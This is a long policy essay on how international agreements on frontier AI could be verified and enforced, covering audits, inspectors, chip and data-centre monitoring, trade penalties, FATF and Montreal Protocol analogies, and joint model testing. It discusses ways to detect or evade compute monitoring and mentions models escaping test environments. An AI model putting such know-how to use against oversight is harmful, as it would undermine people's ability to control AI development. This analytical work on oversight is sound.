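Standard questions make it easier to compare developers and notice when one has avoided a question. A developer that lies in a published report also takes a legal risk in countries that punish deceptive statements. But a developer can decline to take part, or describe its procedures without mentioning times when its staff ignored them. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged annual reports on their laboratories since 1987, but the first Soviet reports left out the country's biological weapons programme.

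Peer review, which the Basel committee uses for banking rules, adds scrutiny by other governments. The OECD also uses it for its 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials. Examiners from two member countries visit a third, interview its prosecutors and companies, and publish their findings. In 2008 they strongly criticised Britain's outdated bribery law, two years after Britain had dropped an investigation into an arms deal with Saudi Arabia. Parliament passed a new law in 2010. Domestic campaigners had demanded one for years, so the review was only part of the reason.

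Peer review suits promises that a government carries out in public, such as passing a law or staffing a regulator. Reviewers could find out in a week whether a signatory of the Paris Call had set up its confidential channel for whistleblowers. But they would learn little about what a developer was training, because the host government might not know.

Auditors can go further because they see internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines such an audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, based on secure access to non-public information. It distinguishes four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited examination of a particular system to continuous monitoring of the company with methods designed to withstand deliberate deception. Two rival governments would need something near the top level, which nobody can yet provide, but an audit at the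 lowest level could still catch an honest company's mistakes.

An auditor can have full access to a company and still lack independence from it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had full access to the energy company Enron, which paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts, and Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The six companies that signed the White House accord will choose and pay their own auditors, and no comparable board inspects AI auditors.

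Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, designed an audit to check whether a company keeps a promise to slow its research on more capable models. The company would log every job on its chips, with the hours used, the type of chip, the model and the purpose. It would then publish the share of its computing that went into making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% without a slowdown to 20% with one, and serving customers takes 51% during the slowdown. They concede that the basic version isn't robust enough, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to misreport. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional checks. An error of that size would hardly obscure the fall in their example, but it could hide a smaller slowdown.

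### Inspectors on site

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked what left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 such arrangements in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. When a treaty had two members, they inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with many members, an international body supplied the inspectors in 47% of cases. Those bodies also used cameras, seals and other remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

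The figures show what negotiators chose, not necessarily what worked best, but there are practical reasons for their choices. Two states can send teams to each other, but this would be unmanageable among a hundred. A neutral inspector's findings are also harder to dismiss as propaganda.

According to Lawfare, Sam Altman of OpenAI and others have suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for governing AI. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) includes the agency among its five case studies because it promotes a useful technology while inspecting facilities for signs of weapons work. The agency carries out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 facilities. However, before the 1991 Gulf War it was inspecting Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Governments responded in 1997 with a stronger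 inspection agreement, which each state can choose to accept or reject.

AI would be harder to inspect than chemicals or uranium. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a model that attacks computer networks, so an inspector would have to judge what a model can do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that most of the chemical inspectors' procedures from 1997 still work, while AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months. An AI inspectorate would also compete with AI companies for staff, as national regulators do. Arms inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers earn $500,000 to $3 million.

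### Checks on chips and data centres

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months in buildings that consume a lot of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checking this activity into two parts. Inspectors must establish that a state's declared computing is what the state claims, and that the state has no large undeclared computing operation. Chemical inspectors did well at checking declared activity but badly at ruling out undeclared activity.

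*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method for checking declared data centres. An operator records what its chips did, and inspectors confirm as much of the record as they can. The operator then has to show that the unconfirmed hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

A hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors confirm 95% of them, the remaining 1.08 million could supply about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, well below a limit of 10²⁵. In a data centre ten times larger, the unconfirmed 5% would be enough to exceed the limit. Inspectors therefore need more precise records from larger operators, and from all operators if the limit is lowered.

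Inspectors could check a record by rerunning part of the declared work and comparing the results. But the code and data are valuable, so both sides would need a data centre that each trusted not to leak them, and none exists. Baker and colleagues propose several other ways to compare a record with what the chips did. Security features inside a chip could log its activity. Devices attached to the cables could record the data passing between chips, and power meters could show whether the electricity used matches the declared work.

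Baker and colleagues also recommend whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, because these need no new technology. Together with the three kinds of device, they make six layers of verification. Each layer is largely independent of the rest, so a cheat who got past one would still face the others.

| Method | Available now? | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
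| Visits and cameras at declared sites | Yes, if the host allows access | Sites that nobody has declared |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Yes | Small, loyal groups of staff |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Yes | Smaller facilities that look like other buildings |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Partly, with no international register | Chips sold before tracking began |
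| Power meters and devices on cables | Needs research and trials | Not yet proven against a determined state |
| Logging by the chips themselves | Some security features exist | Older or insecure chips, and makers whom one side distrusts |
| Rerunning work in a jointly trusted data centre | No | Work that can't be repeated exactly |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI chips and examines how well each kind of measure would work as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. It finds that efforts to detect undeclared data centres are likely to fail first, while monitoring known chips becomes more expensive but remains possible. New chips are also fairly easy to follow, since one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones and only three companies make the fast memory they need.

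Satellites can find most data centres with at least the computing power of about 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), if nobody is hiding them. In one test, an automated classifier recognised every site above roughly that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure comes from a single analysis of public images and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also don't think outsiders could rule out a facility several times that size if a state were actively hiding it.

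Under the same assumptions, 10,000 such chips would need about four weeks to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, and about nine months to perform 10²⁶. Satellites alone could therefore be used to check a high limit on computation but not a low one. A register of chips would cover much of what satellites miss. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would identify many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for.

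The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would be very hard to verify with these methods. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, track chips and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. That threshold is about one six-hundredth the size of the clusters that satellites can reliably find. The coalition would therefore have to rely on honest declarations when states join, a nearly complete register of chips, and staff willing to report violations. The research ban would be even harder to enforce, because satellites can't detect the exchange of ideas.

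Even measuring computing perfectly might not protect anyone, because any fixed limit goes out of date, as the debate over California's threshold illustrates. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities without another training run, by reasoning for longer when people use it.

Researchers are nonetheless fairly optimistic about large data centres. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think governments could verify rules on these centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install specialised monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one device for monitoring existing chips in less than two years, but they warn that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. Harack and colleagues foresee severe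 political obstacles to verifying rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons, which is discouraging for the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva.

### The secrets an inspection reveals

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left underground testing legal.

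Daley argues that AI makes this old problem worse. An inspector checking the size of a training run might also learn how fast a country can assemble computing power, which sites do military work, and how a leading company trains its models. If governments restrict what inspectors see, they leave more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement at home can use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because the software that detects a violation can also extract secrets from data that seems harmless, including data inspectors collected years earlier.

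The record of the two weapons conventions suggests that this objection is serious but not always decisive. The main American chemical industry association supported the chemical convention and helped negotiators design inspections, but American drug companies fought routine visits under the biological protocol because they thought the visits would expose valuable processes. Daley cites work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who attribute part of the difference to the technology. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, and the equipment around it may contain unrelated trade secrets. Frontier data centres are large and visible, like missile silos, but they mix permitted and forbidden work, like fermenters.

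Governments can protect secrets during an inspection by controlling what inspectors see. Chemical inspections already allow "managed access", which lets a host remove confidential papers and cover sensitive equipment as long as it finds another way to address the inspectors' concern. A stricter method is to build an instrument that reveals only the answer to an agreed question. British and Norwegian scientists began developing one for nuclear warheads in 2007. It measures the radiation from a sealed container and shows a green or red light, but not the measurements that would reveal the weapon's design.

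An AI version might report only that a training run stayed below the limit. Daley calls this property "filterability" and wants the inspected state to be able to verify what the instrument collected, kept and passed on. He admits that it is still conjecture whether anyone can achieve this against a hostile government. Each side would also want to examine the instrument for hidden functions, including any that could switch off that side's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any action that a monitoring device can take against a data centre.

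For now, governments that want strong verification would have to accept intrusive visits. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet, so inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately. This addresses the concern that verification is impossible, but not the concern about spying, because the methods that best protect secrets still need research.

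The objection also matters less for modest agreements. Daley's example is a duty to declare large training runs in advance, without limiting them. Each government would give up some secrecy and gain some warning. He thinks this would appeal to both only if neither expected a small lead to become permanent, because a leading government that expected to win outright would have no reason to warn its rival. An agreement to report serious incidents would reveal even less, although hidden incidents would be hard to detect.

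Some preparation for verification can begin before governments agree on limits. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US and China use their dialogue to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together.

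An international group of seismologists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators later used their work in the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley wants a similar group for AI to work in short cycles and measure how quickly each method of checking compliance gives warning, what it misses and what confidential information it leaks. The group would have to include people trusted by both the US and Chinese governments. It would also need access to real data centres, which only the companies and their governments can provide.

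## Penalties, rewards and who takes part

Even perfect monitoring can only detect violations by states that have made a commitment. The United States and China signed neither the September Call nor the Paris Call, so nobody can accuse them of breaking either. Members of an agreement can try to persuade outsiders to join by penalizing those that stay out or rewarding those that come in.

### How trade limits can tip states into joining

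In the earlier example, there were 20 states, and each could restrain its developers. A state that did so lost 10 but gave every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. The coalition stopped growing at four members. Now suppose each member also limits its trade with outsiders, and every outsider loses 1 for each member that does this.

If *k* states are already in, an outsider gets 3*k* from their restraint and loses *k* to their trade limits, which leaves 2*k*. If it joins, there are *k* + 1 members, so it gets 3(*k* + 1) − 10 = 3*k* − 7 and escapes the limits. Joining is at least as good as staying out if

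3*k* − 7 ≥ 2*k*, or *k* ≥ 7

Restraint leaves a state 7 worse off (its own 10 minus its own 3). The limits now also take away 7 once seven members impose them.

| States already in | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from joining | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| 6 | 12 | 11 | −1 |
| 7 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 8 | 16 | 17 | 1 |
| 19 | 38 | 50 | 12 |

Each new member leaves the states still outside worse off. Once the coalition has eight members, it therefore grows by itself until all 20 states have joined. Leaving the full coalition would lower a state's payoff from 50 to 38, whereas without the trade limits it would raise it to 57.

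But a coalition of four still won't grow one state at a time, because the fifth state would lose 3 by joining. The same rules can therefore produce a coalition of four or of twenty, depending on whether enough states join together at the start. Negotiators can help by having the treaty take effect only after, say, nine states have ratified it. A state that ratifies early then risks nothing if the others don't follow.

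The calculation leaves out the harm to members, who also lose customers and suppliers when they limit trade. If a member loses 0.5 for each outsider it limits trade with, a state that joins *k* others loses 0.5 × (19 − *k*), and the break-even point rises from 7 members to 11. Each member of a coalition of four would lose 8 by limiting trade with the 16 outsiders, to protect a gain of 2, so no outsider would believe the threat. If the limits themselves don't harm members but outsiders retaliate in kind, the break-even point is 13.

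The states in the example are also all the same size. A large outsider can withstand the limits more easily, trade with other outsiders, or withhold something the members need.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade limits and fund

The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed out and offered payment for joining. From 1990 members could not import the listed chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to them. They later stopped importing refrigerators, air conditioners and other goods that contained the chemicals. They also considered a ban on goods made using the chemicals, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113, but decided it wasn't feasible.

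A non-member could escape the limits by showing a meeting of the members that it was complying with the same targets. The penalty was therefore for using the chemicals rather than for staying outside the agreement.

The protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals in 1986. By the time the import ban began in 1990, the members therefore made up most of the market, and an outsider could no longer sell the chemicals to them. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, and the trade limits seem to have been an important reason. By 2009 every member of the UN had joined.

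Members rarely had to apply the limits for long, because the outsiders kept joining. This makes the effect hard to measure, since a threat that works leaves few cases of punishment to study.

Trade limits alone would have been a poor way to respond to China and India's refusal to join. Both had huge populations that were about to buy their first refrigerators. They argued that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage and should pay for the alternatives. In 1990 members agreed to set up a fund with $160 million for its first three years, and up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

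The fund pays "incremental costs", the extra costs of switching. If a factory needs $2 million for new equipment but the new process will save it $500,000, the fund pays $1.5 million. Developing countries hold half the seats on the committee that approves projects, so they don't have to accept whatever the donors offer. The fund has received more than $4 billion since it began.

The fund and the trade limits came at about the same time, while substitutes were getting cheaper, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. But the evidence for the fund goes beyond timing, because China and India had stated their condition for joining in advance and joined after the other governments met it.

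### The money-laundering blacklist

The Montreal trade limits were legal duties that each member had to enforce at its border. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, relies much less on law to put pressure on states. It issues non-binding recommendations on how to stop criminals and terrorists from moving money. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards.

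Examiners from other countries review each state's laws and how well it applies them. FATF then publishes two lists of states with serious weaknesses. The "grey list" covers states that have agreed to fix their problems under closer monitoring, and the "black list" covers those that have not done enough and are not cooperating. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study published by the Inter-American Development Bank, calls the listings FATF's most prominent means of enforcement. In the worst cases FATF asks governments to restrict business with a listed state, but for most of the lists' history it did so only for Iran and North Korea.

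For everyone else, the penalty is supposed to come from banks. A bank in London that handles dirty money from a listed country may face a fine from its own regulator, so it may check customers from that country more closely, charge them more or drop them. The listed government sees money leaving and passes the laws that FATF wants.

The political scientist Julia Morse tested this account in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). She compared listed and unlisted states over time, using data on whether they had criminalized terrorist financing and on how money moved through international banks. She found that banks moved resources away from listed states and that listing significantly increased the number of states with such laws. Thailand fits this pattern. FATF listed it in 2010 and moved it to a harsher list in February 2012. Thailand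 passed a law on terrorist financing in early 2013, and FATF took it off the list that June.

The part about banks may be wrong. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, re-examined the statistics and got results that cast doubt on it. Later tests with more complete data found no significant link between listing and cross-border bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. One explanation is that banks already have dozens of other lists to check and buy detailed information on individual customers from specialised companies, so learning that a customer's country is on the grey list adds little.

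Both sides think that listing has made governments act, so they disagree less than it seems. If the sceptics are right, finance ministers fear a loss that mostly doesn't happen. Such a penalty costs everyone little, but it could stop working once enough ministers look at the figures.

Passing a law is also the easiest part of what FATF asks for. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, reports that 96% of states fully or largely comply with the recommendation to make money laundering a crime. Yet leaked documents showed that Swiss bankers at HSBC had helped clients hide about €180 billion from tax authorities. In field experiments, banks often failed to screen customers as the law requires, and those in wealthy countries were among the worst. Critics call this kind of compliance box-ticking, and an AI agreement that graded states on whether they had passed a testing law would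 invite it too.

There is good evidence that countries comply with FATF, but poor evidence that its lists make anyone safer. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* argues that we still know surprisingly little about whether the lists reduce terrorism or money laundering, although its own findings are preliminary.

The complaints about fairness are at least as serious. Most listed states have been developing countries. FATF gave the United States its lowest grade in 2016 for letting people hide who owns a company, but never listed it. *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, says that member countries are politicising decisions that should be technical. FATF has since changed its criteria to concentrate on richer countries and give the poorest more time.

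Listing can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the government's failings, such as migrants who send money home or charities that lose their bank accounts. FATF (2026) tells countries to ensure that their measures do not disrupt or discourage humanitarian aid, legitimate charity work or remittances. But a bank that makes little money from a small charity may still find it simpler to close the account.

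### Who holds the levers over AI

States that want to influence an outsider's AI policy have four main levers, and different states hold them.

| Lever | Who holds it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a large market | The EU, the United States, China, India | Doesn't reach models that a developer uses only internally |
| Chips and the machines that make them | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | Members lose sales, and the target has a reason to build its own |
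| Access to the best models | American developers and their government | Users can switch to models that anyone can download |
| Shared benefits, such as computing power, expertise or money | Rich states and large developers | Somebody has to pay, and rivals may gain from what members share |

Europe can use access to its market as leverage without American consent. The EU's AI Act already binds any developer that sells models there. This works a little like the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, except that it applies to companies whether or not their government has joined an agreement. However, if the EU shut out a leading American model, its own businesses would lose a tool their competitors were using, so the model's developer may doubt that the EU would do it.

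Access to advanced chips is probably the strongest lever over China, and the United States already uses it. In the week of the Shenzhen summit in November, Washington restricted remote access to these chips. Experts cited in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) say this closed a significant loophole that had let users access billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best chips.

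But these limits do little to encourage safety, because China can't escape them by behaving more safely. Under the Montreal Protocol, an outsider could regain trade by meeting the targets, and a country can leave FATF's lists by fixing its laws. If China required every developer to test for dangerous capabilities, it would still face the American chip controls, because they are meant to preserve the American lead. To use chips as an incentive for safety, the United States would have to offer to relax some of the controls in return for safety measures it could verify.

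Chip limits also show how much members can lose. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. In June 2026 the Dutch trade minister signed up to an American-led alliance on chips and AI in Washington. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch government was lobbying there the same week against a bill that would let the United States block some of ASML's sales to China.

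The threat to withhold American technology may also weaken over time, because it will have less force if China no longer needs that technology. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence think the United States and China are moving towards parity in AI and that China could lead in large language models by 2030, according to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026).

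Private companies control most access to AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve users in China, so they have no access left to withdraw there. They could offer early access to governments that adopt safety rules, but Chinese developers release capable models that anyone can download for free, and many governments would settle for those.

Rewards suit the many states that have no frontier developer. The September Call's request to share expertise and evaluation with every region is a first step towards something like the ozone fund. Such a fund could pay for testing staff and computing power in states that joined. It would have less effect on the two states with the most developers, which need neither money nor expertise. China joined the ozone agreement for a share of $80 million, but it hopes to win the race to develop frontier AI, and no plausible fund could pay it enough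 to drop out.

A FATF for AI would face a similar limit. Chip sellers, cloud companies, insurers and investors could take the banks' role and treat a listed country as risky. That might stop a small state from attracting developers by promising not to regulate them. It would hardly work against the United States, where most of those companies have their headquarters.

### American opposition to global rules

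The United States rejected international controls on AI at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, calling itself the leader in frontier superintelligence, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). At the same meeting, however, Dario Amodei, who heads one American developer, said poorly managed AI could put humanity as a whole at risk. Sam Altman, who heads another, said governments should shape the most important decisions and that "at the international level, this will require co-operation," according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

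President Trump went further at the Asia-Pacific (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. He told the other leaders that the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation or any other attempt to control or suppress AI. He also said that AI was almost entirely good but had some bad elements, which people had to manage very carefully, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) also reports both statements.

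The administration has a coherent case against global rules. Most countries that would vote on them have no frontier developer, so they could slow American companies without slowing any of their own. If American companies obeyed a rule that others secretly ignored, the others would take the lead, and verification is not yet good enough to rule that out. *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (IANS, 2026) also quotes Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, as arguing that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Countries that still lack hospitals and power stations may well agree with him.

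Two of these arguments apply more to badly designed rules than to rules in general. A treaty could give states with developers a veto over limits and start with duties that are easy to check. The administration's other aim is harder to accommodate. Helberg said at the Hudson Institute that winning the race included making American-led systems "the global default". A government with that aim will be wary of any rule that treats its companies and their rivals alike.

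The United States is open to some arrangements, however. It agreed to the incident channel with China, and Trump has accepted the idea of minimum guardrails between the two countries. The United States seems to prefer deals it can negotiate itself and leave easily.

### China's call for coordination

China has taken nearly the opposite position in public. At the Security Council its representative, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", The News International reports. He wanted more open-source cooperation and said that technology companies should submit to public regulation. In Shenzhen, President Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and asked both countries to keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes. In 2025 China also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

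There are good reasons to doubt how much China would accept in practice. In 2024 it declined to support a set of principles on military AI that the United States endorsed. Whatever it thinks about safety, a country that is behind also benefits from open-source cooperation and from rules that slow the leader. China can call for global rules with little risk of having to follow them, as long as the United States can be relied on to refuse them.

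None of this shows that China is insincere. An escaped model could damage Chinese power stations as easily as American ones, and the Chinese Communist Party dislikes technology it can't control. The United States could learn more by making a specific offer, such as mutual notice of the largest training runs, checked by inspectors. If China refused, the doubters would have evidence. For now, each government can blame the other without having to say what it would agree to.

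### Who stayed out of the Paris Call

Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did, so the text still covers part of the American industry. But Google and Meta could release a dangerous model as easily as the companies that signed.

It isn't clear why Google and Meta stayed out. Both signed the White House accord in September, so they don't object to voluntary promises in general. Google has accepted the EU's code of practice, while Meta has refused it. They may have stayed out because the Paris text gives a company almost nothing for signing. Its signatories plan a repository of evaluation results, but it will be public, so non-signatories will be able to read it too. No government has said that it will buy only from signatories or give them faster approval. Companies can therefore get the benefits without signing, like the sixteen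 free riders in the case of the coalition of four.

Governments that signed could change this without a new treaty. Their agencies spend a lot on software, and nine governments could require any supplier of frontier models to meet the Call's terms. The requirement would have to name specific duties, since almost any company could claim to meet the current wording.

### A strict club or a wide agreement

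An agreement can set strict rules for a few willing states or weaker rules for many. In the example of 20 states without trade limits, a strict club of four achieves a total gain of 200, out of a possible 1,000. All 20 states would achieve the same gain by each doing a fifth of what the club demands, so the wide agreement is better if it gets every state to do more than that. Few of the AI declarations seem to have come close to that level.

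A club can also grow by using trade limits to press outsiders to join, whereas a wide agreement has hardly any outsiders to press. The ozone agreement began with the states that used most of the chemicals, and FATF began with a small group of rich countries. Both now cover nearly the whole world. But the states that joined later had to accept rules that others had written, and in FATF's case many still resent this.

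At the Security Council, Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, argued for including countries like his. He said the Council should not wait for a collapse before organising collective defences, and he warned against both too much regulation and too little. A wide agreement gives such countries a say and can settle shared definitions. It would also let a state like Australia learn of an incident in its own systems without belonging to a smaller group of states.

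In November 2026 the United States formed its own club for a different purpose, with the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, which concerns the security of AI supply chains. Early reports, including EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), followed the Financial Times in counting nine governments. The State Department lists ten: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. InternetUA's version of the shorter list leaves out Singapore.

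The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an initiative the United States launched in December 2025 to make its partners less dependent on China for chips, minerals and other parts of the supply chain. Members agreed to share responsibility for protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure. They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of AI in industry, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security (Bureaucracy Times, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). None of the five deals with whether a model is safe. The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* comes closest to addressing model safety, stating that "trustworthy systems" are essential to security and prosperity.

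Even this club has few strict rules so far. The San Francisco text contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or how much had been spent. The ozone fund, by contrast, had a budget and a committee to run it.

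Pax Silica has still grown quickly. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, it has 24 countries, plus the EU and Taiwan, and 35 economies signed a looser statement on AI's opportunities in June. Bean notes that critics call the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and find it odd that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. According to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, the European Commission has confirmed that the founding declaration is not legally binding, and France has been one of the initiative's loudest critics.

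China's reaction shows that a club can provoke opposition from countries outside it. Its foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the declaration a blockade of the AI supply chain. The complaint has some force because China cannot qualify for membership by changing how it handles AI, though state media would probably say the same about any American-led group. If China responds by holding back minerals, both sides lose, as in the version of the example with retaliation.

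The San Francisco group has most of the means a safety club would need to apply penalties and rewards. Its members design the leading chips, make much of their memory and are paying for some of the largest new data centres. Other Pax Silica members, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, supply most of what is missing. Five of the ten San Francisco governments also backed one of the autumn's two safety texts: Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the September Call, and Japan and the United Kingdom signed the Paris Call. However, the group has no safety rule to enforce. The Paris signatories have the beginnings of one, but they have not attached any penalties or rewards to it.

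For AI, the size of a club matters less than which states are in it. A club that included the United States, China and the main chip makers would be small but would cover nearly every frontier developer. A strict club without China could prevent accidents at American companies, which would be valuable, but its members would keep asking what Chinese developers were doing. A wide agreement that included neither country would have almost no developers to restrain.

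Since neither country will join a global regime soon, members of the American club could start by adding a safety condition to the chip exports they already control. The United States already sets security and reporting requirements when it lets companies in the Gulf buy large numbers of advanced chips. It could also require them to report any model that escapes its test environment, and it could offer every buyer the same terms. Trump might accept this more readily than a UN treaty because the United States would write the rule and could withdraw it.

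## Keeping cooperation going between summits

An American administration can remove conditions that an earlier one attached to chip exports. An agreement is harder to drop if officials keep working on it together between summits, although some international bodies meet for decades and achieve very little.

### What regular work adds to a signature

Europe's work on acid rain shows how shared methods can improve rules. Governments began measuring air pollution jointly in the late 1970s. In the sulphur protocol of 1985 they settled for the same 30% cut for everyone, partly because they didn't yet know which countries' emissions did the most damage. By 1994 scientists had mapped how much acid the soil and lakes of each region could absorb, and had a computer model of where each country's sulphur came down. Governments used both in a new protocol that year to set a different limit for each country.

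Regular meetings also give a government a reason to keep a promise now. Suppose a minister rates the burden of keeping a pledge at 4, and the embarrassment of attending the next meeting without having kept it at 6. The minister will keep the pledge if the chance of a next meeting is more than two-thirds (4 ÷ 6). If the meetings seem likely to end, or the next host seems likely to change the subject, the minister can quietly drop the pledge.

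A process run by a leader's personal staff may end when the leader leaves office. One with permanent staff, a budget and a written mandate usually continues unless a new government closes it. But a new government can keep the staff and give them different work, as happened with the main international body for testing AI.

### A network of testing institutes

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a network of AI safety institutes, according to TIME. It first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. The United States took the chair, and the other nine members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. China has never been a member.

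The members agreed to work on safety research, methods for testing models, common ways to interpret the results, and bringing in more countries, according to the *FACT SHEET* from NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute. Governments and foundations also promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. The largest contribution for the first year, $3.8 million, was to come through the American aid agency USAID, which the Trump administration shut down in 2025.

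### What the joint tests found

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint testing exercise in the weeks before the San Francisco meeting. They ran three public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released. The first consisted of school mathematics problems. The second used questions about short texts, including some that couldn't be answered from the texts, to check whether the model would make up an answer. The third, which the American institute ran, covered fourteen languages, and the model did best in English. None of the tests measured a dangerous ability, because the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test a model together.

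All three teams reported scores on the first two tests, and the scores differed, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*:

| Score out of 100 | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Questions about a text | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The teams exchanged code and logs to find out why their mathematics scores differed. They traced the gap to how each team's software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and to how much the model could write before the software cut it off. On the second test, the American team got more out of the same model because it had spent longer refining its instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step.

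Differences like these could decide whether a rule applies. If a treaty had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80 on the second test, Llama would have needed them in Washington but not in London or Singapore. The teams discussed registering their methods before a test, so that nobody could change the methods after seeing the scores.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it with six other members, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The United States was not among the participants listed.

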